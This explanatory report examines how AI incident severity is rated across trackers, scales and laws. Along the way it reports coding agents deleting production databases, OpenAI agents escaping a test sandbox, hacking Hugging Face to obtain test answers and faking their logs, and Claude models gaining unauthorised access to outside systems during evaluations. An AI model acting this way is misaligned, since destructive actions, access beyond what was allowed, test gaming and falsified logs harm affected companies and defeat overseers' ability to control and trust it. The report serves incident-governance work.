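# Resolving ambiguous cases when rating the severity of AI incidents

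## What a severity rating is and why some cases are ambiguous

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm. Public databases, AI companies and regulators keep records of these events, and many of them give each record a severity rating, which grades how bad the harm was or, on some scales, how bad it could have been. Without ratings, very different events would count equally. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue with human editors, includes both crashes of self-driving cars and an offensive machine translation of a royal birthday ceremony.

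An incident is ambiguous when the available evidence supports more than one level of the severity scale. Two careful people can then rate it differently without either making a mistake.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

Several later schemes build on definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as any event or series of events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes a company's financial losses. A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. Hazards include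 near misses, which are events that would have caused harm if circumstances had been slightly different.

The AI Incident Database can count a near miss as an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that its editors accept "an alleged harm or near harm event". The paper's example is a set of Uber's self-driving cars that ran red lights, which the database files as Incident 8 but which would be a hazard under the OECD's wording. The word "alleged" also admits events that nobody has proved. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and listed the border between a realised incident and a near miss among the open questions. A rater therefore has to know whose definition applies before picking a severity level.

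### Levels, anchors and tie-break rules

Most severity scales are ordinal, meaning their levels are ranked but not equally spaced. The OECD's terms for actual harm work this way. Every disaster is also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident, but the definitions don't specify how much worse one is than another. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) defends ordinal scales on the ground that exact numerical scores for AI harm are often arbitrary or inconsistent where they exist at all. Ordinary arithmetic doesn't work on an ordinal scale, so two incidents at level 2 do not add up to one at level 4.

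Designers make levels usable by attaching anchors, which are concrete descriptions or numbers that mark each level. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a five-level scale whose top level, "catastrophic", starts at more than one million deaths or at financial losses of $100 billion. For privacy, the anchor for the same level is the phrase "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy", and a rater has to judge whether an event fits it.

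Anchors also leave gaps. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) describes a 0-to-5 scale that a language model uses to grade the danger in medical answers written for patients. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin rates a 5, and suggesting a saline rinse from the pharmacy rates a 1. Only levels 1, 3 and 5 have anchors, and the model can give a 2 or a 4 when an answer falls in between. That helps with an answer halfway between two anchors, but it doesn't settle whether an answer slightly worse than the level 3 anchor should get a 3 or a 4.

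A tie-break rule is a written instruction for choosing a level in an ambiguous case, such as "if two levels fit, take the higher one". Rounding up means choosing the higher of the levels that fit, and rounding down means choosing the lower. Without a written rule, raters still round, but each does so by habit, and later readers can't tell which way.

### An example, and what its rating should measure

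In an invented incident, a company lets a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, work on its live systems. The agent deletes the company's customer records, and a backup restores most of them. The company does not disclose its financial loss. It blames the agent, while the agent's developer blames a badly written instruction from the company's staff.

Something close to this happened in late April 2026, when the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides booking software to car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and the disruption lasted about 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

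Someone who is asked how serious the invented case was could answer any of three questions. The first is how bad the harm was, meaning the records lost for good, the interruption and the money. The second is how likely the same thing is to happen again, which depends on how many companies give such agents permission to delete things. The third is how strong the evidence is that the agent did it and that the losses were as described.

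An incident's severity, its likelihood of recurring and the strength of the evidence for it can easily change independently. If the company takes away the agent's permission to delete records, a repeat becomes less likely, but last month's harm stays the same. If an auditor confirms the loss, the evidence improves, but the harm is again unchanged. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences, so a rater who marks an incident up because it could easily recur is rating risk instead of severity. If a rater marks an incident down because the reports are thin, a low grade could mean either a small harm that everyone can verify or a large one that nobody has yet confirmed, and those call for quite different responses.

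Some frameworks partly separate these questions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a reporting form with separate fields for severity, the AI system's part in the event and the quantity of harm. But the severity field still combines how bad the harm is with whether it has happened, because its options are "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster". Treating these options as a single ranking would put a hazard that could have killed people below an incident that cost a firm a little money.

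### Five sources of doubt

Even a rater who considers only harm will find the coding-agent case hard to grade, most obviously because facts are missing. Nobody outside the company knows what the deletion cost or how many records the backup failed to restore. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the person writing the record from facts that are unattainable, for instance because the system's logs no longer exist. A law that compels companies to report would help with unavailable facts, but they point out that some information would still be missing.

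Facts that emerge later can also change how severe an incident appears. The OECD's entry on PocketOS, whose text is AI-generated, describes "significant data loss" and treats the harm as realised. The cloud provider at first indicated that it could not recover the data. It then restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). A rater working from the first reports would have graded a permanent loss of customer records, but a few days later would have graded a long outage. The AI Incident Database used more guarded wording. Its incident title, which appears above *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), describes the agent as "reportedly" deleting the data.

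Cause is a separate matter, and people often dispute it. In December 2025 an Amazon cloud service was interrupted. The Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes and the tool chose to "delete and recreate" the environment. Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and brought no customer inquiries, and it flatly denies a second outage that the newspaper reported. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents about a wider run of incidents at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting the documents were written for.

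Amazon argues that the harm could have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues think such counterfactual questions are sometimes impossible to answer. But people who disagree about the cause can still agree on the severity. In the coding-agent case, the customers lost the same records whoever was at fault. The event is also an AI incident on either account under the OECD's definition, which covers the use of an AI system as well as its malfunction, and indirect as well as direct harm. The dispute does affect what is recorded as the cause and, under narrower definitions, whether the event belongs in the collection. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, separate cause from severity in their procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. They first ask whether AI was a causal factor, and with what confidence, and grade the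 harm only at a later step.

A case can also be ambiguous because the potential harm was worse than the actual harm. Had the backup failed, the company might have lost every customer record it held, so a rater has to decide whether to count only the records that were lost or also those that nearly were. Gomez and colleagues met the same problem when they tried their procedure on ten incidents, one of which was the exposure of a database on a platform for AI agents. On their five-level scale, the harm that occurred was level 2 or 3, but the harm that attackers could have done was level 4 or 5. Further investigation would not close that gap, because both ratings are correct, one for actual harm and the other for potential harm. The procedure's separate test for near misses caught the case and produced an alert, which is one step below full escalation.

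Harm can also be spread over many events or many people. Suppose each of the company's customers loses an hour re-entering details. Each suffers little, but there may be a hundred thousand of them. Or suppose the same agent makes the same mistake at forty other companies. A rater could record forty-one small incidents or a single large one, and that choice determines the severity before anyone consults an anchor. Paeth and colleagues describe this tension in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could be counted as one incident or as one for every family. Perset and Aranda included "series of events" in their definition partly so that small incidents could add up to a serious one, but the phrase doesn't specify when to combine them.

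Finally, it can be unclear which of two levels a case belongs to even when all the facts are known. The OECD separates an incident from a serious incident by whether the harm to property was "serious". Suppose the company's published accounts show that the deletion cost it two weeks' revenue. This is clearly harm to property, but whether it is serious harm depends on what "serious" means, and Perset and Aranda accept that the answer depends heavily on context and may differ between jurisdictions. A numerical threshold reduces the ambiguity, but a loss estimated at "around a million dollars" could still fall on either side of a million-dollar threshold.

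Gomez and colleagues, perhaps unintentionally, give grounds for rating the same case both 3 and 4. They discuss the sexualised deepfakes that users made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. They write that each image might score 2 or 3, while the pattern across millions of images reaches 4 or 5. But elsewhere in the paper, under the scale's quantified descriptions, the case reaches level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none. This is because the descriptions don't cover distress or loss of dignity well, and the scale has no method for combining categories.

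More evidence often fills in missing facts and sometimes settles a dispute over cause. It helps much less with the other three sources of ambiguity: whether to grade possible harm, how to group events, and where "serious" begins. Whoever runs the scale has to decide these, and waiting for better information may never settle them.

### What the rating is for

How to make those decisions depends on what the rating is used for. The three main uses are deciding what to investigate, deciding what to report to an authority, and counting incidents over time. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat a reporting system's policy goal and whether its reports should cover only harm that has already occurred as separate design choices. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on what incident reports are for, and note that different purposes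 require different information.

For a team deciding what to investigate, the most important thing about the coding-agent case is that every customer record was nearly lost. Grading it as though the backup had failed wastes some hours of staff time if the worry proves baseless, but missing a real weakness could do far more harm. The team therefore has a reason to round up, within limits. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already strain the people who check them, and a team that rounds everything up will soon be unable to tell which alert to read first.

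Reporting works differently because an outside body sets the reporting threshold, the level of harm or danger at which an incident must be reported to an authority. Some laws count only harm that has occurred. Under such a law, the records that the backup saved do not count towards the threshold, however alarming the engineers found the episode.

Consistency matters most when severity ratings are used to count incidents over time. Someone using a public tracker that rates severity, such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker, wants to know whether serious incidents are becoming more common. For that purpose, treating the coding-agent case the same way as a similar case from three years earlier matters more than whether it gets the higher or lower grade. If the curators rounded ambiguous cases down until last year and round them up now, the number of severe incidents will rise even if nothing else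 has changed.

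## Harm scales used by public incident trackers

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds classifications, including severity ratings, to reports collected by the AI Incident Database. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to its main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* An LLM rater, meaning a large language model instructed to assign severity levels, produces the ratings in a pipeline that Arcola AI built and runs.

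The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker rates each incident separately for 13 kinds of harm, according to the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. Ten date from the tracker's early versions. Five of the ten cover tangible harm to people's bodies, their finances, their property, infrastructure and the environment. The other five are differential treatment (such as discrimination), toxic or malicious content, loss of privacy, violations of human and civil rights, and harm to democratic norms. The tracker has recently added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed an export of the tracker's data from 10 June 2026 that still had only the first ten.

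Every category has the same five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and an incident gets a separate rating in each category instead of a single grade. A fatal crash might get a 3 for physical harm, a 2 for property damage and a 1 for everything else.

The scale applies to individual incidents and, according to the MIT page, misses harm that builds up across many events, such as worker displacement. The tracker also follows the database editors' decisions about whether to file repeated failures as one incident or many.

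### How the pipeline arrives at a rating

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original pipeline, which made two requests to Claude Sonnet for each incident. In the first, the model read the reports, summarised the incident and listed the harms in each category. In the second, it rated the severity of those harms using only the structured list, without the original reports' commentary, because Mylius found that the commentary contributed to misclassifications.

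Because the two steps are separate, any harm the first step misses goes unrated, and a qualifier such as "reportedly" in a news story is lost unless the first step keeps it. The tool stores a short justification for every decision so that errors can be traced. It also gives each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information.

Mylius automated the process mainly because the number of incidents was growing. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The pipeline can apply one to every incident, and reapply it whenever the scale changes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the pipeline was still running on Claude Sonnet 4, and describes a first small test of the ratings against human reviewers.

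### What the levels mean

The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* contains a full set of anchors for a scale of this kind. Its designers adapted them from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and from severity scales that Mylius published in 2024. The tracker's scale derives from the same sources. The survey's anchors for two tangible harms and one intangible harm are as follows.

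| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | None, up to "noticeable bias" |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | "Clear to systemic discrimination" |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | "Widespread to institutionalized discrimination" |
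| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | "Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions" |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | "Systemic oppression at global scale" |

Even the columns with numbers are ambiguous. "Casualties" usually includes the injured, so three badly hurt people fit level 2 and, read literally, also level 3. The designers seem to have meant deaths, since level 2 includes the words "no loss of life", but they don't say so in the table. A loss of exactly $1 million fits two levels, and a loss of $50 billion fits none, a gap the survey's designers acknowledge.

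The column for differential treatment is much harder to use. "Systemic" appears at levels 2, 4 and 5, and a rater who has decided that a hiring tool's bias is systemic still has to decide whether it is also "institutionalized". Intangible harms can be defined more precisely. For privacy, the survey uses head counts, so a breach of identifiable data is level 2 if it affects up to 1,000 people and level 3 if it affects up to a million. Head counts make the rating easier but don't measure how much each person suffered.

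### Whether the tracker uses the same anchors

The tracker's anchors may differ from the survey's. At least one anchor changed while the survey was being prepared. In a draft that six experts tried out, catastrophic financial loss began at $10 billion. The designers then raised the threshold to $100 billion, partly because some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so no level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The tracker may still use the lower threshold. It also has three newer categories that the survey lacks.

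Giudici and colleagues print a few rows of the tracker's June export, which allow a partial check against the survey's anchors. Incident 3, the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft that killed 346 people, is rated 4 for direct physical harm. Incident 2, which injured warehouse workers, is rated 2. Both ratings fit the anchors.

The financial ratings fit the survey's anchors less well. The same export has ten incidents at level 5 for direct financial loss. Ten AI incidents that each cost more than $100 billion would be remarkable, unless the model counts falls in a company's share price. It is at least as likely that the tracker's top level starts lower or that the model sometimes rates too high. The survey's anchors are therefore a reasonable guide to the tracker's levels for physical harm, but a financial 5 in the tracker can't be assumed to mean a loss of more than $100 billion.

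### What "negligible" includes

On the tracker, "negligible" covers both incidents with a little harm of a given type and incidents with none reported. In the June export, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents score 1 (negligible) for direct financial loss. That figure doesn't separate incidents that cost somebody a few hundred dollars from those that cost nobody anything. In some categories, nearly every incident is at the lowest level. According to an earlier version of the tracker's page on MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident had scored above negligible for direct environmental damage.

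The export's values run from 0 to 5, although the public scale has only five levels. Giudici and colleagues treat 0 as the absence of any recorded harm. But Incident 1, in which children were harmed mainly by malicious content, has a 1 for physical harm, which probably also means none. Anyone counting harmful incidents from this data would do better to start at level 2.

### Direct, indirect and inferred ratings

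The export contains 30 ratings per incident, three for each of ten kinds of harm. The direct rating covers harm that the incident caused immediately, the indirect rating covers harm one step removed from the incident, and the inferred rating covers harm that the model deduced from the incident's description. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier *Incident View* page labelled the direct and indirect scores "reported", which suggests that only the inferred ratings go beyond what the sources state.

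In the coding-agent case, an agent deletes a company's customer records and a backup restores most of them. The company's loss of records would count as direct harm. If its customers then lost their own bookings, that would count as indirect harm. The company never disclosed what the incident cost it, so that cost could only appear as an inferred rating.

Giudici and colleagues calculated a score for how far each category's ratings lean towards the upper levels. Of the ten categories, financial loss had the widest gap between direct and inferred ratings, with scores of 0.31 and 0.37. This is probably because news reports often describe an incident without giving its cost, and the model fills in an estimate. Counting inferred ratings will therefore produce more serious financial incidents than counting direct ratings from the same data.

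### Comparing levels across categories

Mylius says the levels are not necessarily equivalent across categories. A 4 for privacy is worse than a 3 for privacy, but the scale doesn't establish whether it is better or worse than a 4 for physical harm. The survey's designers had the same worry about their version. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which they placed at level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million that marks level 5 for physical harm.

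The tracker's charts make this easy to forget because they treat a score of 4 the same way in every category of harm. On the timeline, the MIT AI Risk Initiative explains, users can select incidents in which any category passed a chosen threshold. A preset on the page for individual incidents sorts them by their highest score in any category, with the most severe first. With 13 categories instead of 10, each incident has three more chances to reach a high score under both functions, which matters when comparing counts from before and after the change.

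Experts in the survey had to use the highest severity level if several types of harm were possible, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran it. This rule settles which type of harm determines the rating, but it doesn't help a rater who is undecided between two levels for a single type of harm.

### The CSET framework and its predecessor

CSET's framework inspired the tracker's categories but not its severity levels. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which sets out the framework, leaves severity to future work. The framework is used to decide whether an AI harm took place, which requires four things: someone or something that suffered, a harm or a reasonable chance of one, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

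The link requires that the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. In 2017, an AI-powered driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi. Hoffmann and Frase don't count the crash as an AI harm, because staff had failed to deploy the train's brakes after a maintenance check. The dispute over blame in the coding-agent case could therefore keep the incident out of a collection that follows CSET, but not out of one that follows the OECD's wider definition.

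Hoffmann and Frase also sort cases by how close they came to causing harm. Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a "harm issue", because the same fault could plausibly injure someone later. In the version of the framework written for the AI Incident Database, these distinctions apply only to tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss. For intangible harm, such as discrimination, the reports seldom contained enough detail to distinguish harm that had occurred from harm that might have.

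Annotators who use this version record a "tangible harm level", a field in the AI Incident Database. The level records how close an incident came to causing harm. It doesn't measure severity, although its name suggests it does, so scraped skin and a plane crash both count as harm events.

An older CSET taxonomy, from 2021, does rate the overall severity of each incident as negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical, or as "unclear/unknown". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines moderate harm to include cases where people were injured but nobody died, or where someone's financial or property interests were "materially affected". Severe harm includes the death or grave injury of a small number of people, and critical harm includes the deaths of many.

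Every definition from minor upwards also covers harm that nearly occurred. An incident in which a car almost kills a pedestrian is therefore rated severe, as if the pedestrian had died. A separate field records whether the harm happened, so users can try to remove the near misses, but this often fails because 44 of the 100 incidents that CSET annotated are unclear. Of the rest, 41 have the value "harm caused" and 15 "near miss".

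The severity grades have fewer unknowns. Annotators graded 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marked 16 as unclear, which leaves at most one critical. Another field records deaths in eight of the incidents. At most seven incidents can be severe or critical, so at least one fatal incident must have received a lower grade or none, even though death is one of the anchors for "severe". Two annotators had assessed each incident independently, followed by peer review.

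The definitions also don't include a rule for when to choose "unclear/unknown" for severity. The same page does include one for whether the harm was intentional: annotators should choose "unclear" if the evidence is contradictory or insufficient. Applying that rule to severity would help when facts are missing, but not when the facts are known and two grades fit.

### The OECD and AIAAIC

The OECD's classes are broader. Perset and Aranda distinguish three classes of actual harm (incident, serious incident and disaster) from two classes of potential harm (hazard and serious hazard). An incident is serious if it involves, for example, a death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A serious hazard is one that could plausibly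 lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

With so few classes, most events that kill people fall into the same class. A car crash that kills one person and the Boeing crashes that killed 346 are both serious incidents, unless the Boeing crashes overwhelmed a community. The survey's anchors put the car crash at level 3 and the Boeing crashes at level 4. But level 4 covers everything from mass casualties to a million deaths, so more levels only partly solve the problem.

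The definition of a disaster has an advantage over the dollar and casualty figures because it depends on who was hit. An outage that a large city can handle in an afternoon might overwhelm a small island. But to apply the definition, a rater needs to know something about the community's resources, and a news report about an AI failure will rarely include that.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the public repository AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". An event with only potential harm can therefore count as an incident, whereas the OECD would record it as a hazard. The word "sudden" seems to exclude harm that accumulates slowly. The definition has no levels of severity, and we found no severity scale for the repository.

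These differences affect the totals as well as the grades. Hoffmann and Frase observed that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database both showed steep growth but very different absolute numbers, which they attributed to differences in definitions and in how each collects cases. Counts of serious incidents from different trackers therefore aren't directly comparable.

| Scale | What it rates | Levels | Near misses | Written instruction for doubtful cases |
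|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Harm from one incident, in each of 13 categories | Five, negligible to catastrophic | No separate class; no reported harm counts as negligible | None found for choosing between levels |
| CSETv0 | Overall harm from one incident | Five, negligible to critical, plus unclear/unknown | Same grade as if the harm had happened; separate field marks them | None found; "unclear/unknown" has no rule for its use |
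| CSET AI Harm Framework | Whether an AI harm occurred or could have | No severity levels; harm event, near miss or other harm issue | Separate class, for tangible harm | Annotation guide covers complicated situations; no severity levels to choose between |
| OECD classes | Seriousness of actual or potential harm | Incident, serious incident, disaster; hazard, serious hazard | Count as hazards | None found |
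| AIAAIC definition | Whether an event belongs in the repository | No severity levels found | Potential harm is enough for an incident | None found |

None of the three scales that grade severity appears to have a tie-break rule, so their raters have to round by habit.

### The coding-agent case on two scales

The coding-agent case shows how far two of these scales can diverge. Suppose the company's loss becomes public and comes to $400,000. Using the survey's anchors as a stand-in for the tracker's scale, the financial loss is level 2, or "minor". Nobody was hurt, the deletion exposed no private data, and the interruption was brief, so the other categories stay at or near negligible. The customer records that the backup saved do not count toward the reported harm.

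On CSETv0, the same case is probably "moderate", the third of five grades, because a loss of $400,000 would materially affect the finances of a small software company. The grade would be the same even if the final bill had been trivial, because the company nearly lost all its customer records, and the definition of "moderate" includes interests that were nearly materially affected. "Severe" would require disruption on at least a regional scale, someone's death or grave injury, or a near miss of one of these.

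The near miss explains only part of the gap. The survey's anchors measure money in absolute terms, while "materially affected" depends on who lost it. Suppose a similar agent costs a multinational bank $2 million, with no danger of a larger loss. The bank's loss is level 3 on the survey's anchors, above the software company's level 2. On CSETv0 it is only limited damage, so it is "minor", below the software company's "moderate". Since the two scales rank these incidents in opposite orders, no table could convert grades on one into grades on the other.

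## How AI companies and their regulators grade incidents

A legal duty to report incidents is a severity scale with two levels. A company has to report incidents at or above the reporting threshold, but not those below it. The company usually makes this rating itself, often within days and without all the facts. If it rates an incident too low, the authority may never hear of it, and nobody outside the company can correct the mistake. The people who run a public tracker, by contrast, can raise an incident's rating when more news comes out.

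### Where the laws set the threshold

The EU's AI Act requires reports of any "serious incident". The definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers incidents in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: a death or serious harm to someone's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm has to have happened, so near misses don't count. The definition gives no figures for financial loss or the number of people affected. It includes any breach of fundamental rights, however small, although harm to property must be serious.

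Article 73 of the Act sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for any other qualifying incident. These are better read as grades of urgency than of severity, since a failure of the electricity grid has a shorter deadline than a death.

Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which both companies signed, sets deadlines for these reports. It also adds a type of incident that the Act's definition lacks, a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model. This includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, the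 numbers that make up a trained model. Signatories must report such a breach even if it caused no injury or damage.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, as the public broadcaster KQED explains in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Any of four events qualifies:

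- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

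The deception clause doesn't apply if the deception occurred in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this clause is also the only one of the four that doesn't require actual harm. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

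These anchors produce some odd results. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it if one person breaks a wrist as a result, but not if the result is $900 million in damage and no injuries, unless the deception clause applies.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law, SB 315, both use California's definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the RAISE Act tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act also sets up an office to monitor incidents (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

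| Duty | In force | Must harm have occurred? | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026 on the original timetable; in 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules | Yes | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Yes | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, for signatories | Yes, but a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
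| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes, except under the deception clause | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours |

### Doubtful cases and incomplete reports

The EU and California both let a company report an incident before it has all the facts. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later. Signatories of the Code of Practice update their first report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report when it learns more. Arnold and Llerena describe state laws such as SB 53 as requiring little more than the date and a brief summary, so missing detail is a poor reason not to file.

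EU law also has a rule for doubt about the cause. Under Article 73, a provider has to report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Code has similar wording. Suppose the Act covered the coding agent that deleted a company's customer records. The agent's developer couldn't delay its report because it blamed the customer's badly written instruction, since a link between the agent and the deletion is more than likely.

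Neither the Act nor the Code appears to have a tie-break rule for doubt about severity. A provider that can't tell whether a loss of $400,000 is "serious harm to property" has to decide for itself, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it isn't. SB 53 has no such rule either. EU law on medical devices, for example, does have one, and requires manufacturers to report when they are unsure. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 came close, because its 72-hour reporting period could start once a developer had facts that supported a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred.

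Arnold and Llerena object that California's definition requires companies to know too much before they report an incident. A report is meant to start an investigation, but it often takes an investigation to establish whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event points to a greater risk of catastrophe. They would widen the range of reportable events and keep the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

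The usual argument for a high threshold is that a lower one would bring the authority more trivial reports than it could handle. That argument is much stronger when each report takes weeks to write and read than when it is just a date and a paragraph.

### The Hugging Face breach under California's law

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the intrusion came from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack. They left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, summarises Hugging Face's timeline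 as roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. No one was injured, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

At a hearing of California's legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold", the news site Mission Local reports. The breach injured no one and caused no damage on the scale of a catastrophe, which rules out three of the four events on California's list. The fourth is the deception clause, and an incident has to meet all three of its conditions.

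The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but uncertain, because public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had given access, published their findings. According to Mission Local, the groups found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The condition now looks much easier to meet than it did at the hearing.

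The second condition concerns the evaluation. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment. The wording therefore supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion over KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The third condition, that the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to apply. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets it, since a break-in with little financial damage falls far short of mass injury. But Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and one could reasonably argue that so many agents attacking an outside company without instructions is evidence of a greater risk. The definition has no standard for "materially", so the case was ambiguous, and the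 state in effect chose the lower rating.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries might mention an incident below the threshold, but only if the developer thinks it relevant to such a risk.

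OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The word "could" would bring in some near misses, but only those that involve breaking into someone else's systems. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, goes further and recommends mandatory reports of near misses generally, and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

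### The same breach in the EU

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI. The most natural basis for the notification is the Code of Practice, whose category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event well. The four harms in the Act fit less well, unless a break-in at a technology company counts as serious harm to property or exposed enough personal data to infringe fundamental rights. The law may not have required the notification, since a company can report as a precaution. Still, OpenAI treated the breach as reportable in Europe, while Californian officials placed it below their threshold.

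Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of the article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient.

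Anthropic's case came from a review of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. IST reports that the company found three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic counted incidents by organisation; counting by run would have given six incidents for the same harm.

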